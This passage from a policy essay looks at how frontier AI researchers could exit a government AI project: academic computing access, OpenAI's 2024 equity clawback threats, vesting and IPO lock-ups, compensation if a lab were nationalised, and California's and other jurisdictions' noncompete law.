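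Academics can also study large models that others have trained. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need its weights but don't have to train it themselves. The leading Chinese models have public weights, but running them takes a lot of memory. Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. One of Utah's servers, with eight H200s, has 1,128 gigabytes, while four A100s have at most 320. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents could not link several servers together.

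NAIRR's priorities suit this kind of work, since they include interpretability, security and trust. At Utah, it has supported one project on detecting misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and another on whether compressed language models remain accurate and unbiased. Theory and policy work need very little computing, and in policy, someone who has recently worked at a frontier lab would know things that most professors and officials do not.

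A university researcher could not do large-scale pretraining or test how new training methods behave at the largest scale. They also could not examine the best models before release unless a company or the government gave them access. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar point out that researchers inside the labs use models months ahead of anything the public has. According to OpenAI figures cited in the essay, AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. An academic limited to public models would be slower and less informed.

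Secrecy would widen this gap. NAIRR offers academics access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that could end if both companies joined a merged project (form B). A ban on large private training runs (form C) might hardly affect universities directly, because 1,000 H100s running for a year produce only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far below Grok 4's training total. But the government could still take the chips. Many of NAIRR's machines depend on federal money, and its operations centre already aligns its work with the White House's Genesis Mission.

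### Is a university a good refuge?

The strongest attraction of a university is the freedom to publish. A professor who never held a clearance does not have to submit work for government review before publishing, and US export rules generally exempt basic research that researchers are free to publish. Tenure also protects against dismissal for unpopular views. A new assistant professor usually waits about six years for tenure, but a well-known researcher might be able to negotiate it on arrival.

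People do accept lower pay for this freedom. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, cites studies in which people took industry research jobs that allowed publication at salaries about 20% lower than in jobs that forbade it. A frontier researcher who became a professor would usually take a far larger cut, which savings and a strong dislike of secrecy would make easier to accept.

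Most moves between universities and industry are toward industry. The same essay cites a 2025 paper that modelled careers using nearly seven million publications. Highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry within a year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares an unusually mobile group with an unusually settled one, so it exaggerates the effect of either youth or fame alone. It still suggests that universities have the most trouble keeping the researchers a classified project would most want.

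Some researchers could return to a university because they kept a post there while working in industry. LeCun remained a professor at New York University while he worked at Meta, and Mayrhofer had his chair in Linz when he resigned from Google. Others would face a hiring process that often takes most of a year. That is too long for a foreign researcher with 60 days to find a new sponsor, though a temporary research post can come through faster.

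Computing may matter more than money to many of these people, and anyone who would leave Google for lack of it is unlikely to be satisfied with four GPUs. Andrew Dai left Google after concluding that he could not get enough computing there to improve how AI understands images, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, left for OpenAI shortly after Google cut his team's share of computing, according to the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

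That argument against universities is good for people whose main skill is running enormous training jobs, but weaker for those who are good at choosing questions and designing experiments, since the CSET respondents thought talent was scarcer than chips. A researcher of the second kind might help a university group more than another rack of servers, at least until the researcher's knowledge of the labs' methods went out of date.

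### Funding and classified work at universities

NAIRR users must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, make their results openly available and let NAIRR publish their names. Only a few of its resources require US citizenship, which makes it useful to researchers who could not get a clearance. Companies that provide resources sit on the committee that matches projects to machines, and NAIRR's partners include Google, OpenAI, Palantir and the Defense Department. A researcher who had just resigned from one of these partners might not want it to see their plans. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the companies.

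Ordinary grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new awards in fiscal year 2025, although its total funding held steady, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Researchers also risk political interference. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that, of 4,003 American academics surveyed across all fields, 8% had a federal grant canceled in 2025 and 20% had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. Those laws mostly target teaching and research on race and diversity, so AI researchers may have had less trouble than these averages imply. But an administration that wanted to discourage criticism of its AI project could put pressure on a critic's university.

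Some universities also do classified work. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins do much of it for the Defense Department, mostly away from the main campuses. The University of California, whose San Diego campus leads NAIRR's new centre, ran Los Alamos for the government from 1943 and still helps to manage it. Laboratories like these already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so a classified AI project might well use them.

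Campus departments are usually safer for an objector. MIT and Stanford, for example, keep classified research off their main campuses. Protest helped bring about this separation. In 1973, after years of student opposition, MIT gave up the Draper Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. Draper became an independent company and continued the work.

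## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the wealth that lets researchers stop working

A researcher with enough savings can refuse a classified project without finding another employer. Many people at the frontier labs are rich enough to retire, at least on paper, but much of their wealth is in shares of the company they would be leaving. Their employer decides when they receive the shares and often when they can sell them. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise to stay silent.

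### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or admit that the agreement existed. Willison (2024) quotes Piper's finding that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Companies often offer departing staff extra pay for their silence, but OpenAI's employees had to sign to be sure of keeping pay they had already earned.

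Sam Altman replied the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that the company had never used it and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Piper then published company documents that Altman had signed, which gave OpenAI broad power over staff equity. Altman may not have read everything he signed. But the people leaving could not know that OpenAI would never carry out the threat, and in two cases that Piper described they had only a week to decide.

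Before any of this was public, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, refused to sign his exit agreement. TIME reported that he stood to lose about $2 million in equity. He wrote online that this was probably about 85% of his family's net worth, and that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from disclosing OpenAI's methods, though he could criticise its judgement.

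On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The main exceptions were people whose agreements bound both sides. So Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity, but he expected to lose it when he made his decision. Very few researchers are known to have risked most of their family's wealth to speak freely.

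### How a lab can use equity to hold people

Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own their shares, usually over about four years. People who leave keep what has vested and lose the rest. Many companies have a "cliff", an initial period during which nothing vests. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI cut its cliff from a year to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, partly so new staff could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

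Anthropic still had a six-month vesting cliff in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned after four months. He was afraid that AI could kill everyone, and his objection had nothing to do with secrecy or military contracts. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but expected a company under pressure to race to start cutting corners. He was more credible because he left two months before his equity would have started to vest, and so could say he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and a sceptic could object that this gives him a stake in a rival.

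A clawback takes back something the employee already owns. Companies normally reserve it for fraud or serious misconduct. OpenAI could threaten it more widely because its staff then held units rather than ordinary shares. The units entitled staff to part of the company's future profits, and the rules governing the units let the company cancel them.

Exclusion from share sales is less drastic but can hurt almost as much. A private company's shares have no public market, so employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale to investors. Employees whom the company excludes may own millions on paper and be unable to spend any of it. CNBC reported in June 2024 that former OpenAI employees could sell at most $2 million each in recent tender offers, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI then said it would give both groups the same limit.

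A non-disparagement clause restricts what people may say, but it doesn't affect their shares unless the company links the two, as OpenAI did. Without that link, the company's main remedy is to sue, which would draw attention to the criticism. Sofia Liguori, who says she is never allowed to criticise Google, talked to the BBC about her resignation despite the restrictions in her contract, according to Financial Express. Such clauses may work best on people who were already reluctant to speak.

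### Turning shares into money

Vested shares can be hard to sell even when nobody threatens to cancel them. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months there, holding about $700,000 in shares, a large part of his net worth. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he could not sell them until the company had gone public and a lock-up period had then passed. He advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could, because he thought the shares were more likely to halve in value than to double after a listing. His new company sells training data to AI labs.

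OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer was worth $6.6 billion and valued the company at $500 billion, according to press reports. It was open to current and former employees who had held their shares for at least two years, so Ho would not have qualified.

Anthropic offered its staff a similar sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the plan in February. In April, selected shareholders, including former employees and chief executive Dario Amodei, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each. The sales totaled $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The sellers secured a certain return but missed a large rise in the share price, which was $83 when Anthropic went public in November.

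According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of public trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes results early in 2027. To prevent insider trading, most employees must sell the rest under a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days after filing the plan before the first sale. The lock-up schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* also covers former employees, so resigning does not let anyone sell sooner. The seven founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year.

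Anthropic's share price moved a lot while most staff could do little about it. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $88.30 the next day. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* attributes part of the fall to investors' fear that insiders would sell.

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, and Meta offered a few star researchers far more that year. Anthropic's outstanding stock options, which let holders buy shares at a fixed price, were worth $98 billion on 30 June 2026, and $50 billion worth had already vested. IBTimes UK notes that the filing does not show how this wealth is divided. If the roughly 940 people Anthropic employed at the end of 2024 held just half of the vested options, their holdings would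 average more than $25 million each, though a few would have far more and many far less.

### How long the money would last

An example shows what these holdings could mean for someone thinking of leaving. The share prices come mostly from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, which traces them to March 2025 and adjusts for a later stock split. The other inputs are assumptions: the size of the grants, vesting in equal monthly amounts over four years, spending of $150,000 a year and a tax rate of 50%. Federal and California taxes together can take slightly more than half of a very large stock payout.

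years of spending = shares sold × price × (1 − tax rate) ÷ annual spending

The first researcher joined Anthropic in March 2025, sold some shares in the April 2026 tender offer and leaves in November 2026. The second joined in July 2026 and leaves after six months, just as the first shares vest. Both eventually sell their remaining shares at $83.

| | Joined March 2025 | Joined July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
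| Shares granted | 192,000 | 31,200 |
| Value when granted | $1.08 million, at $5.61 a share | $2 million, at about $64 a share |
| Vested on leaving | 80,000, after 20 months | 3,900, after six months |
| Sold in the tender offer at $25.91 | 20,000 | None |
| Sold later at $83 | 60,000 | 3,900 |
| Total before tax | $5.5 million | $324,000 |
| Total after tax | $2.75 million | $162,000 |
| Years of spending | 18 | 1.1 |
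| Unvested shares lost, at $83 before tax | $9.3 million | $2.3 million |

The first researcher could live for 18 years without working, or about 27 if the money earned 3% a year above inflation. The second could live for 13 months, but would get nothing if they left after four months, as Coxon did. The first researcher's grant was initially worth only about half as much as the second's, so most of the difference comes from joining before the share price rose almost fifteenfold.

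These results depend heavily on the share price and the lock-up. If the price fell by half before the first researcher could sell the remaining 60,000 shares, the money would last 10 years instead of 18. At the end of November 2026, having sold shares only in the tender offer and on the first day of trading, this researcher would have enough cash for a little over three years of spending.

The first researcher also has a better reason to stay than the second. Each month at Anthropic would add 4,000 shares, worth $166,000 after tax, which is more than a year's spending. The second would gain about two months' spending for each month worked. Someone who already has enough for 18 years may not care much about a nineteenth, but turning down another decade of financial security for less than a year's work would take strong feelings.

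Some researchers will have less money than their equity grants suggest because they plan to give much of their equity away. Anthropic matches employees' donations of vested shares to charity, and its founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, though the pledges are not legally binding.

### If the government took over the company

A government takeover could reduce or wipe out the part of this wealth held in unsold shares. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes, including company shares. If Washington bought every share in a listed lab, courts would probably start from the market price, and employees would receive cash for their vested shares. The President might first need Congress's approval, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority.

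*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a much cheaper method, in which the government takes only the two special shares that control most of what happens at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, appoints a majority of the board through its Class T stock. The founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither class has any claim on the company's profits, so the government could take both for far less than Anthropic's market value of more than a trillion dollars.

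Under that plan, employees would keep their ordinary shares and receive no compensation for them. They could sue, arguing that the government had in effect taken the shares by destroying their value. Porcaro thinks their case would be stronger if the government shut the company down than if it kept running the business. Anthropic has also warned investors that the Trust may act against their financial interests, which would weaken the employees' claim. But Porcaro expects judges to be sceptical of such a novel manoeuvre, and thinks engineers might leave.

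The shares could also lose much of their value before any seizure. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former lab employee writing as jhallard imagines a growing conflict in which investors begin to price in political risk. The lab then struggles to raise money for the computing power it has promised to buy, employees' shares lose value, and the government eventually rescues the company in return for control. The Supreme Court said in 1961, in a case about a power company's land rights, that courts can ignore a fall in price caused by the coming seizure itself. But it would be hard to separate that fall from one caused by lost customers or a general slump in AI shares.

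Shareholders in a rescued company may do even worse. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in exchange for an emergency loan. A judge later found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court dismissed their claim altogether in 2017.

So far, political conflict has not had this effect on Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the June export controls among the risks to its business. Yet investors paid $58.90 a share in May, more than double the price in February, when the dispute with the Pentagon became public. This is only modest reassurance, because a serious threat of nationalisation would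 be far more alarming than the loss of some contracts. Early employees, at least, are well protected against a fall in the share price. Anthropic's options have an average exercise price of $2.89, so most would still be worth something if the shares fell by 90%.

Unvested shares have much weaker protection because the employee has not yet earned them. The closest precedent is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel below the market price, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A court could treat a promise of future shares the same way. Corporate buyers usually replace unvested shares with their own awards to keep employees from leaving. The government could do the same, but the Fifth Amendment probably doesn't require it.

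Replacing researchers' pay would be a problem if they became federal employees. Most federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year. A federal criminal statute also bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances, with an exemption for small holdings, generally up to $15,000 in listed shares. The first researcher in the example would have to sell nearly everything, obtain a waiver or stay out of any decision affecting Anthropic. Staying out would be awkward in a project built around Anthropic's models. Another statute restricts what private employers can add to a federal salary, so a lab probably could not let its old grants continue to vest as a reward for government work.

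The government could avoid most of these rules by leaving researchers on a contractor's payroll, as it does at Los Alamos. Contractors can pay more than the civil service, although the government limits how much of a salary they can charge to it. If the contractor were their existing company, researchers might keep their shares and continue to vest. A government that wanted to retain people would have good reason to choose this arrangement, and Aschenbrenner seems to assume something like it in his comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

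### Does wealth make people leave or stay?

Wealth makes it easier for researchers to leave, while unvested shares give them a reason to stay, and those with the most of one often have a lot of the other. jhallard writes that a surprising number of core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that those who matter most to a lab tend to have "the least financial pressure to stay". He expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to leave first if the government forced a lab to change its models. This is one former insider's opinion about an invented scenario, but the figures in Anthropic's prospectus make his claim about researchers' wealth believable.

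Money still doesn't give anyone a reason to leave, and most of the well-paid Google employees who signed the April 2026 letter stayed. Kokotajlo expected to sacrifice most of his wealth, and Coxon would not wait two months for his first shares, so people with strong convictions can leave even when their financial position is bad. But they are also the most likely to make the news, while a researcher who quietly stayed until the next vesting date would not appear in any list of resignations.

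Unvested shares probably affect when researchers leave more than whether they leave. Someone unhappy about a first classified contract can wait six months and leave with much more money. This would help a government that took control gradually, because researchers would always have another vesting date to wait for. A sudden merger of the labs could have the opposite effect if it cancelled unvested shares without replacing them. Researchers would lose their main financial reason to stay, and those who had already sold enough shares could leave immediately.

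A national project could pay researchers enough to stay, but it would be expensive. Anthropic's unvested options alone were worth about $48 billion in June 2026, but the project might want only a few hundred of the people who held them. Cash paid out over several years would give them much the same reason to stay as the shares had.

Under form A, researchers who left one company could sell their shares in a healthy market and receive a new grant from a rival. Under form C, a ban on private frontier training would probably cut the value of every frontier lab at once, so an objector's savings would shrink just as commercial jobs disappeared. Researchers who had sold early and diversified would be much freer to refuse than colleagues with larger holdings in a single lab.

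A government would also object least to retirement, because a retired researcher isn't helping a rival or a foreign state. Retirement is less useful to foreign citizens on work visas, who could retire comfortably elsewhere but cannot simply stay in the United States and live on their savings. It also doesn't have to be permanent. A researcher with enough savings to live on for 18 years could wait to see how the project treated its staff and apply later if the terms improved, whereas one with enough for 13 months would need to start looking for another job fairly soon.

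## California's ban on noncompete agreements

Researchers who refused a classified project would often get their best offers from their old employer's rivals. In much of the world, a noncompete agreement can bar departing staff from working for a rival for a set time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce noncompetes. When Max Schwarzer left OpenAI for Anthropic in March 2026, for example, OpenAI could not have used one to stop him.

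### What section 16600 covers

Perry and Howell date the ban to 1872 in *A Tale of Two Statutes*. With a few exceptions, the current text, *Section 16600* of the California Code (2024), voids any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful occupation or running a lawful business.

The exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership or limited liability company. A buyer who has paid for a company's customers and reputation may ask the seller not to compete with it, so a researcher who sells a start-up to a larger lab could be bound. The sale exception might also matter if the government bought the frontier labs outright to merge them (form B), because it applies to owners who sell their whole stake, and many AI researchers own shares in their employers. Judges have rejected sales arranged mainly to create a noncompete, and they would probably protect an engineer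 with a small holding, but founders would be more exposed.

In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), the Supreme Court of California held that a noncompete was void even though it left the employee free to serve any client except his recent ones. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in Los Angeles, had agreed not to serve those clients for 18 months after leaving. When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, a bank buying part of its tax practice offered him a job. He lost the offer because he would not give up his legal claims against Andersen in return for release from the noncompete. Employers had hoped for years that courts would tolerate such modest restrictions, and federal judges had been allowing "narrow restraints" of this kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008)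 explains that the decision ended the practice. The law firm Proskauer pointed out that an employer might owe damages for using a void clause to interfere with someone's new job.

Two state laws strengthened the ban from January 2024. One wrote the Edwards decision into section 16600, so that judges must void a noncompete "no matter how narrowly tailored". It also extended the section to contracts that the restricted person never signed. This probably includes agreements between two companies not to hire each other's staff. Employers had to tell current and recent employees in writing that any noncompetes in their contracts were void.

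The other law, SB 699, makes noncompetes unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. FW Cook's *California’s New Noncompete Statute Has Nationwide Implications* (2023) gives the example of an executive who signs a noncompete in Texas and then takes a job in California. Before SB 699, California judges sometimes declined to strike down such contracts out of respect for the other state's law, according to JD Supra's *Employers Using Restrictive Covenants*. Workers can also sue under SB 699 and recover their legal fees, according to Littler's *California Reaches Across State Lines*.

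Judges in other states don't have to apply California's ban. Michael Hermalyn left DraftKings, a Boston betting company, for a rival's Los Angeles office in 2024, and a federal court in Massachusetts ordered him not to compete anywhere in the United States for a year. An appeals court upheld the order that September, ruling that Massachusetts law governed his contract despite California's ban. A researcher who signs a contract in California and stays there is much safer than one who moves there to escape a noncompete.

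### Do such laws make people move?

Ronald Gilson, a law professor, made the best-known case for the ban in 1999. Silicon Valley and Route 128, the technology district around Boston, were both strong in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley then pulled far ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, had credited its open culture. Gilson thought this culture arose from the law, because Massachusetts enforced noncompetes while California let engineers take their know-how from firm to firm. Each employer lost some knowledge this way but also gained knowledge from other firms. He regarded the ban as a lucky accident, since California had adopted it as part of a general legal code long before it had a technology industry.

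Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of this account in 2006. They studied college-educated men in the computer industry, using a monthly government survey from 1994 to 2001 that asked people whether they still worked for the same employer. The share changing employers each month was about 0.8 percentage points higher in Silicon Valley than elsewhere, or roughly 40% above the sample average. At those rates, about 29% of Silicon Valley's computer workers would change employer at least once in a year, compared with 22% in an average cluster.

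Workers in other Californian computer clusters changed jobs at similarly high rates, which suggests that state law matters. But Californians outside the computer industry changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although the ban covers them too. The paper suggests that frequent job changes are especially useful in computing, where many firms work on separate parts of the same systems. Its data could not rule out that something else about California influenced the industry.

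Michigan provided a better test. In 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed a list of older statutes, including a ban on noncompetes from 1905. Lawmakers do not seem to have noticed, so the change was unlikely to be a response to anything happening in the job market. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patents to follow inventors, counting someone who patented for one company and later for another as having moved. They then compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce noncompetes. In outline, the calculation was:

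effect = (Michigan after − Michigan before) − (other states after − other states before)

By this measure, inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8%, and by more among those who specialised in narrow technical fields. Patent records miss inventors who move and never patent again, and Michigan's car industry was struggling at the time, although the authors tried to allow for that. In a later study, Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found that Michigan also lost some of its most productive inventors to states that did not enforce noncompetes.

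Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for technology workers. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that mobility rose by about 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Both legal changes shifted mobility by around 10%, much less than the 40% gap that Fallick and his colleagues measured, so much of Silicon Valley's job-hopping probably has other causes. The effect on frontier researchers might be larger than average, since most of them are narrow specialists whose obvious next employers compete directly with their current ones.

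Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman argued in 2020 that neither Silicon Valley's history nor the mobility studies justified a complete ban. They thought noncompetes could encourage firms to invest in their staff. The British Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) gives this some support, citing a study that linked average enforcement to 14% more training in new skills than no enforcement. It also cites a study in which stricter enforcement lowered earnings by up to 4%, and finds no consensus on whether bans help or harm innovation.

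Despite the ban, employers can still look for other ways to keep staff from leaving. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had agreed not to recruit one another's staff, and in 2015 they paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their engineers. Workers may also obey a clause that no court would enforce. Evan Starr and colleagues found that noncompetes were about as common in California as elsewhere, and that people who had signed unenforceable ones still turned down jobs because of them. Frontier researchers can afford lawyers, so such clauses are probably less likely to deter them.

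### London, Seattle and the failed federal rule

Google DeepMind's London staff have less protection. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of their contracts barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025), some senior researchers spent the whole year on garden leave, when they were still paid but could not work for anyone else. Google defended its terms as standard.

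A paid year off is a long time in this field. The best open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so researchers could return to find that free models had overtaken the ones they helped build. Google's terms have not stopped people from leaving. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that three prominent London researchers who had worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, recently went to Anthropic. One of them, John Jumper, shared a Nobel Prize for that work. It is unclear whether Google made them wait before starting.

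English courts enforce a noncompete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. English law sets no maximum length and doesn't generally require employers to pay former employees while the restriction lasts. The Department for Business and Trade estimates that noncompetes cover about 5 million employees in Great Britain and typically last around six months. The loser in court generally pays the winner's legal costs, so many people comply without finding out whether their clause is valid.

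On 9 October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation to restrict noncompetes. Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026) quotes him calling it the "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", after the 1995 judgment that let footballers change clubs freely when their contracts ended. Ingham's *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (2026) reports that finance and consulting lobby groups urged him not to abolish noncompetes altogether. The autumn Budget confirmed that the reform would apply to the whole economy, but according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government has not chosen between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold. The government plans to give details in early 2027. An earlier government promised a three-month limit in 2023 but never introduced it.

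The CMA (2026), Britain's competition authority, favours banning noncompetes below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it. Frontier researchers would almost certainly earn too much to benefit from the ban. A 12-month limit, which some employers told Mishcon de Reya they would accept, would not affect DeepMind's reported terms. The government also plans to consult on wider restrictive practices, which could include garden leave. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) reports that British technology founders complained about garden leave and long notice periods in a letter in September.

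Washington State, home of Microsoft and Amazon, is adopting a ban similar to California's. A law signed in March 2026 will void nearly all noncompetes in the state on 30 June 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) adds that the ban covers terms that cancel benefits when someone joins a competitor, so a lab could not avoid it by taking away a leaver's vested shares. Present law allows noncompetes for employees who earn more than about $127,000 a year, which includes most AI researchers. In 2005, Microsoft sued to enforce a noncompete against Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition researcher who was leaving for Google. A judge let Lee recruit staff for Google in China but temporarily barred him from work on search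 and speech technology, and the companies settled that December.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, finalised a national ban on noncompetes in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas blocked it that August, shortly before it was due to take effect. The FTC voted 3-1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025), and said it would pursue individual employers instead. Orrick (2026) reports that the FTC formally removed the rule on 12 February 2026, after courts had found that it exceeded the agency's powers. A researcher's freedom to change jobs therefore still depends on state law.

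### Would the ban bind a national project?

Congress could override section 16600, because valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. The federal government has restricted job changes in California before. During the Second World War, the War Manpower Commission's sixty-day rule covered the state's shipyards and aircraft plants, regardless of what workers' contracts allowed. More recently, Congress barred people who have held certain intelligence posts from working for foreign governments, for 30 months in most cases and permanently for a few countries. But Congress has usually left California's policy alone. For example, the 2016 federal trade secrets law bars judges from issuing orders that conflict with state bans like California's.

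The President would find it harder to act alone. The FTC lost because courts doubted that Congress had given it power over noncompetes, and an executive order imposing them would raise the same doubt. The administration could instead require its AI contractors to impose noncompetes. This might work, but researchers would have a reasonable chance of stopping it, because courts disagreed over whether President Biden could similarly require federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated.

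If the project hired researchers as civil servants, section 16600 would not apply, since a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations without its consent. Existing federal rules mostly stop former officials from lobbying the government on matters they handled, and leave them free to take another job. So an agency that wanted to keep its researchers from joining private labs would probably need a new statute.

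A private contractor operating in California would normally have to obey the ban. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law on compensation for sick workers because it singled out federal contractors at Hanford, a former plutonium site. Section 16600 treats all employers alike, so it should survive that test. The contractor's best argument might be based on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court set aside state law that conflicted with the government's specifications for a military helicopter. If a lab's government contract required noncompetes, the lab could argue that section 16600 conflicts with the contract in the same way, but the Court has not applied *Boyle* to employment terms like these.

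California's protections might apply only in part to a project on federal land. Some military bases and other federal sites are enclaves, where the state has given up its jurisdiction. State laws in force at the handover generally continue as federal law, unless they conflict with federal policy, but later state laws do not apply without Congress's permission. The ban dates from 1872, so it should survive on the many Californian sites that became enclaves after that. The notice requirement and the right to sue date from 2024, so researchers there probably could not rely on them. They could still cite Edwards, since the judges were interpreting the old statute, but an employer might argue that the law in an enclave is the law as courts understood it at the handover.

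The government could avoid most of these questions by building outside California. Aschenbrenner imagined his colleagues working in the desert, and Nevada and New Mexico both enforce reasonable noncompetes. Florida went further in 2025 by allowing noncompetes of up to four years for many well-paid employees. A researcher who moved to such a site and signed a new contract there would be in roughly Hermalyn's position if they returned to California. Researchers who care about this would have reason to check the contract before moving.

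The government might also prefer to restrain employers by asking labs to agree not to recruit the project's staff. The Defense Production Act gives firms a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out approved voluntary agreements. Section 16600 now seems to cover promises not to recruit, so a court would have to decide whether the federal defence overrode the Californian ban.

The ban matters most under form A, in which commercial rivals are still hiring. If the project absorbed the leading labs or the government blocked private frontier training, the right to join a competitor would matter much less, and noncompetes would hardly be needed.

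### Other ways to hold people

The ban still lets employers pay people to stay. In 2009 the California Supreme Court let Citigroup keep the unvested shares of an employee who resigned, so labs can still use long vesting schedules. They have less freedom to take back money they have already paid. A section added to the Code in 2026 prohibits most contracts that make workers repay an employer when they leave (Vaquill AI, 2026). Under certain conditions, a signing bonus can still carry a repayment term of up to two years. A project could avoid these limits by paying retention bonuses at the end of the period it wanted people to serve.

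A federal agency would have less to offer. It can normally pay a retention incentive of up to 25% of salary. Because federal salaries are capped, that comes to less than $50,000 a year. OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025 was about thirty times that.

Long notice periods are riskier for employers in California. People serving their notice on garden leave are still employees, and an employer may forbid its employees from working for a rival. But a clause that kept someone on the payroll for a year after they resigned would look much like a noncompete, and a judge might well treat it as one. In Britain, where garden leave is well established, the government expects that some employers would use it more if noncompetes were banned.

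Fixed-term contracts could be the project's most effective tool in California. Film studios have long used them to hold actors, and state law lets judges forbid someone with special or "intellectual" skills from working elsewhere during the term, provided the contract pays more than a fairly low minimum. The law limits these contracts to seven years, and the actress Olivia de Havilland successfully enforced that limit against Warner Bros. in 1944. Companies still use them for other employees, including executives. Fox sued Netflix for poaching two executives before their terms ended, and in 2021 an appeals court upheld an order against further poaching. A researcher who signed up for three years could still stop working, since no court would order anyone to train models, but might have to wait until the term ended before joining a competitor.

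### A job without the old employer's secrets

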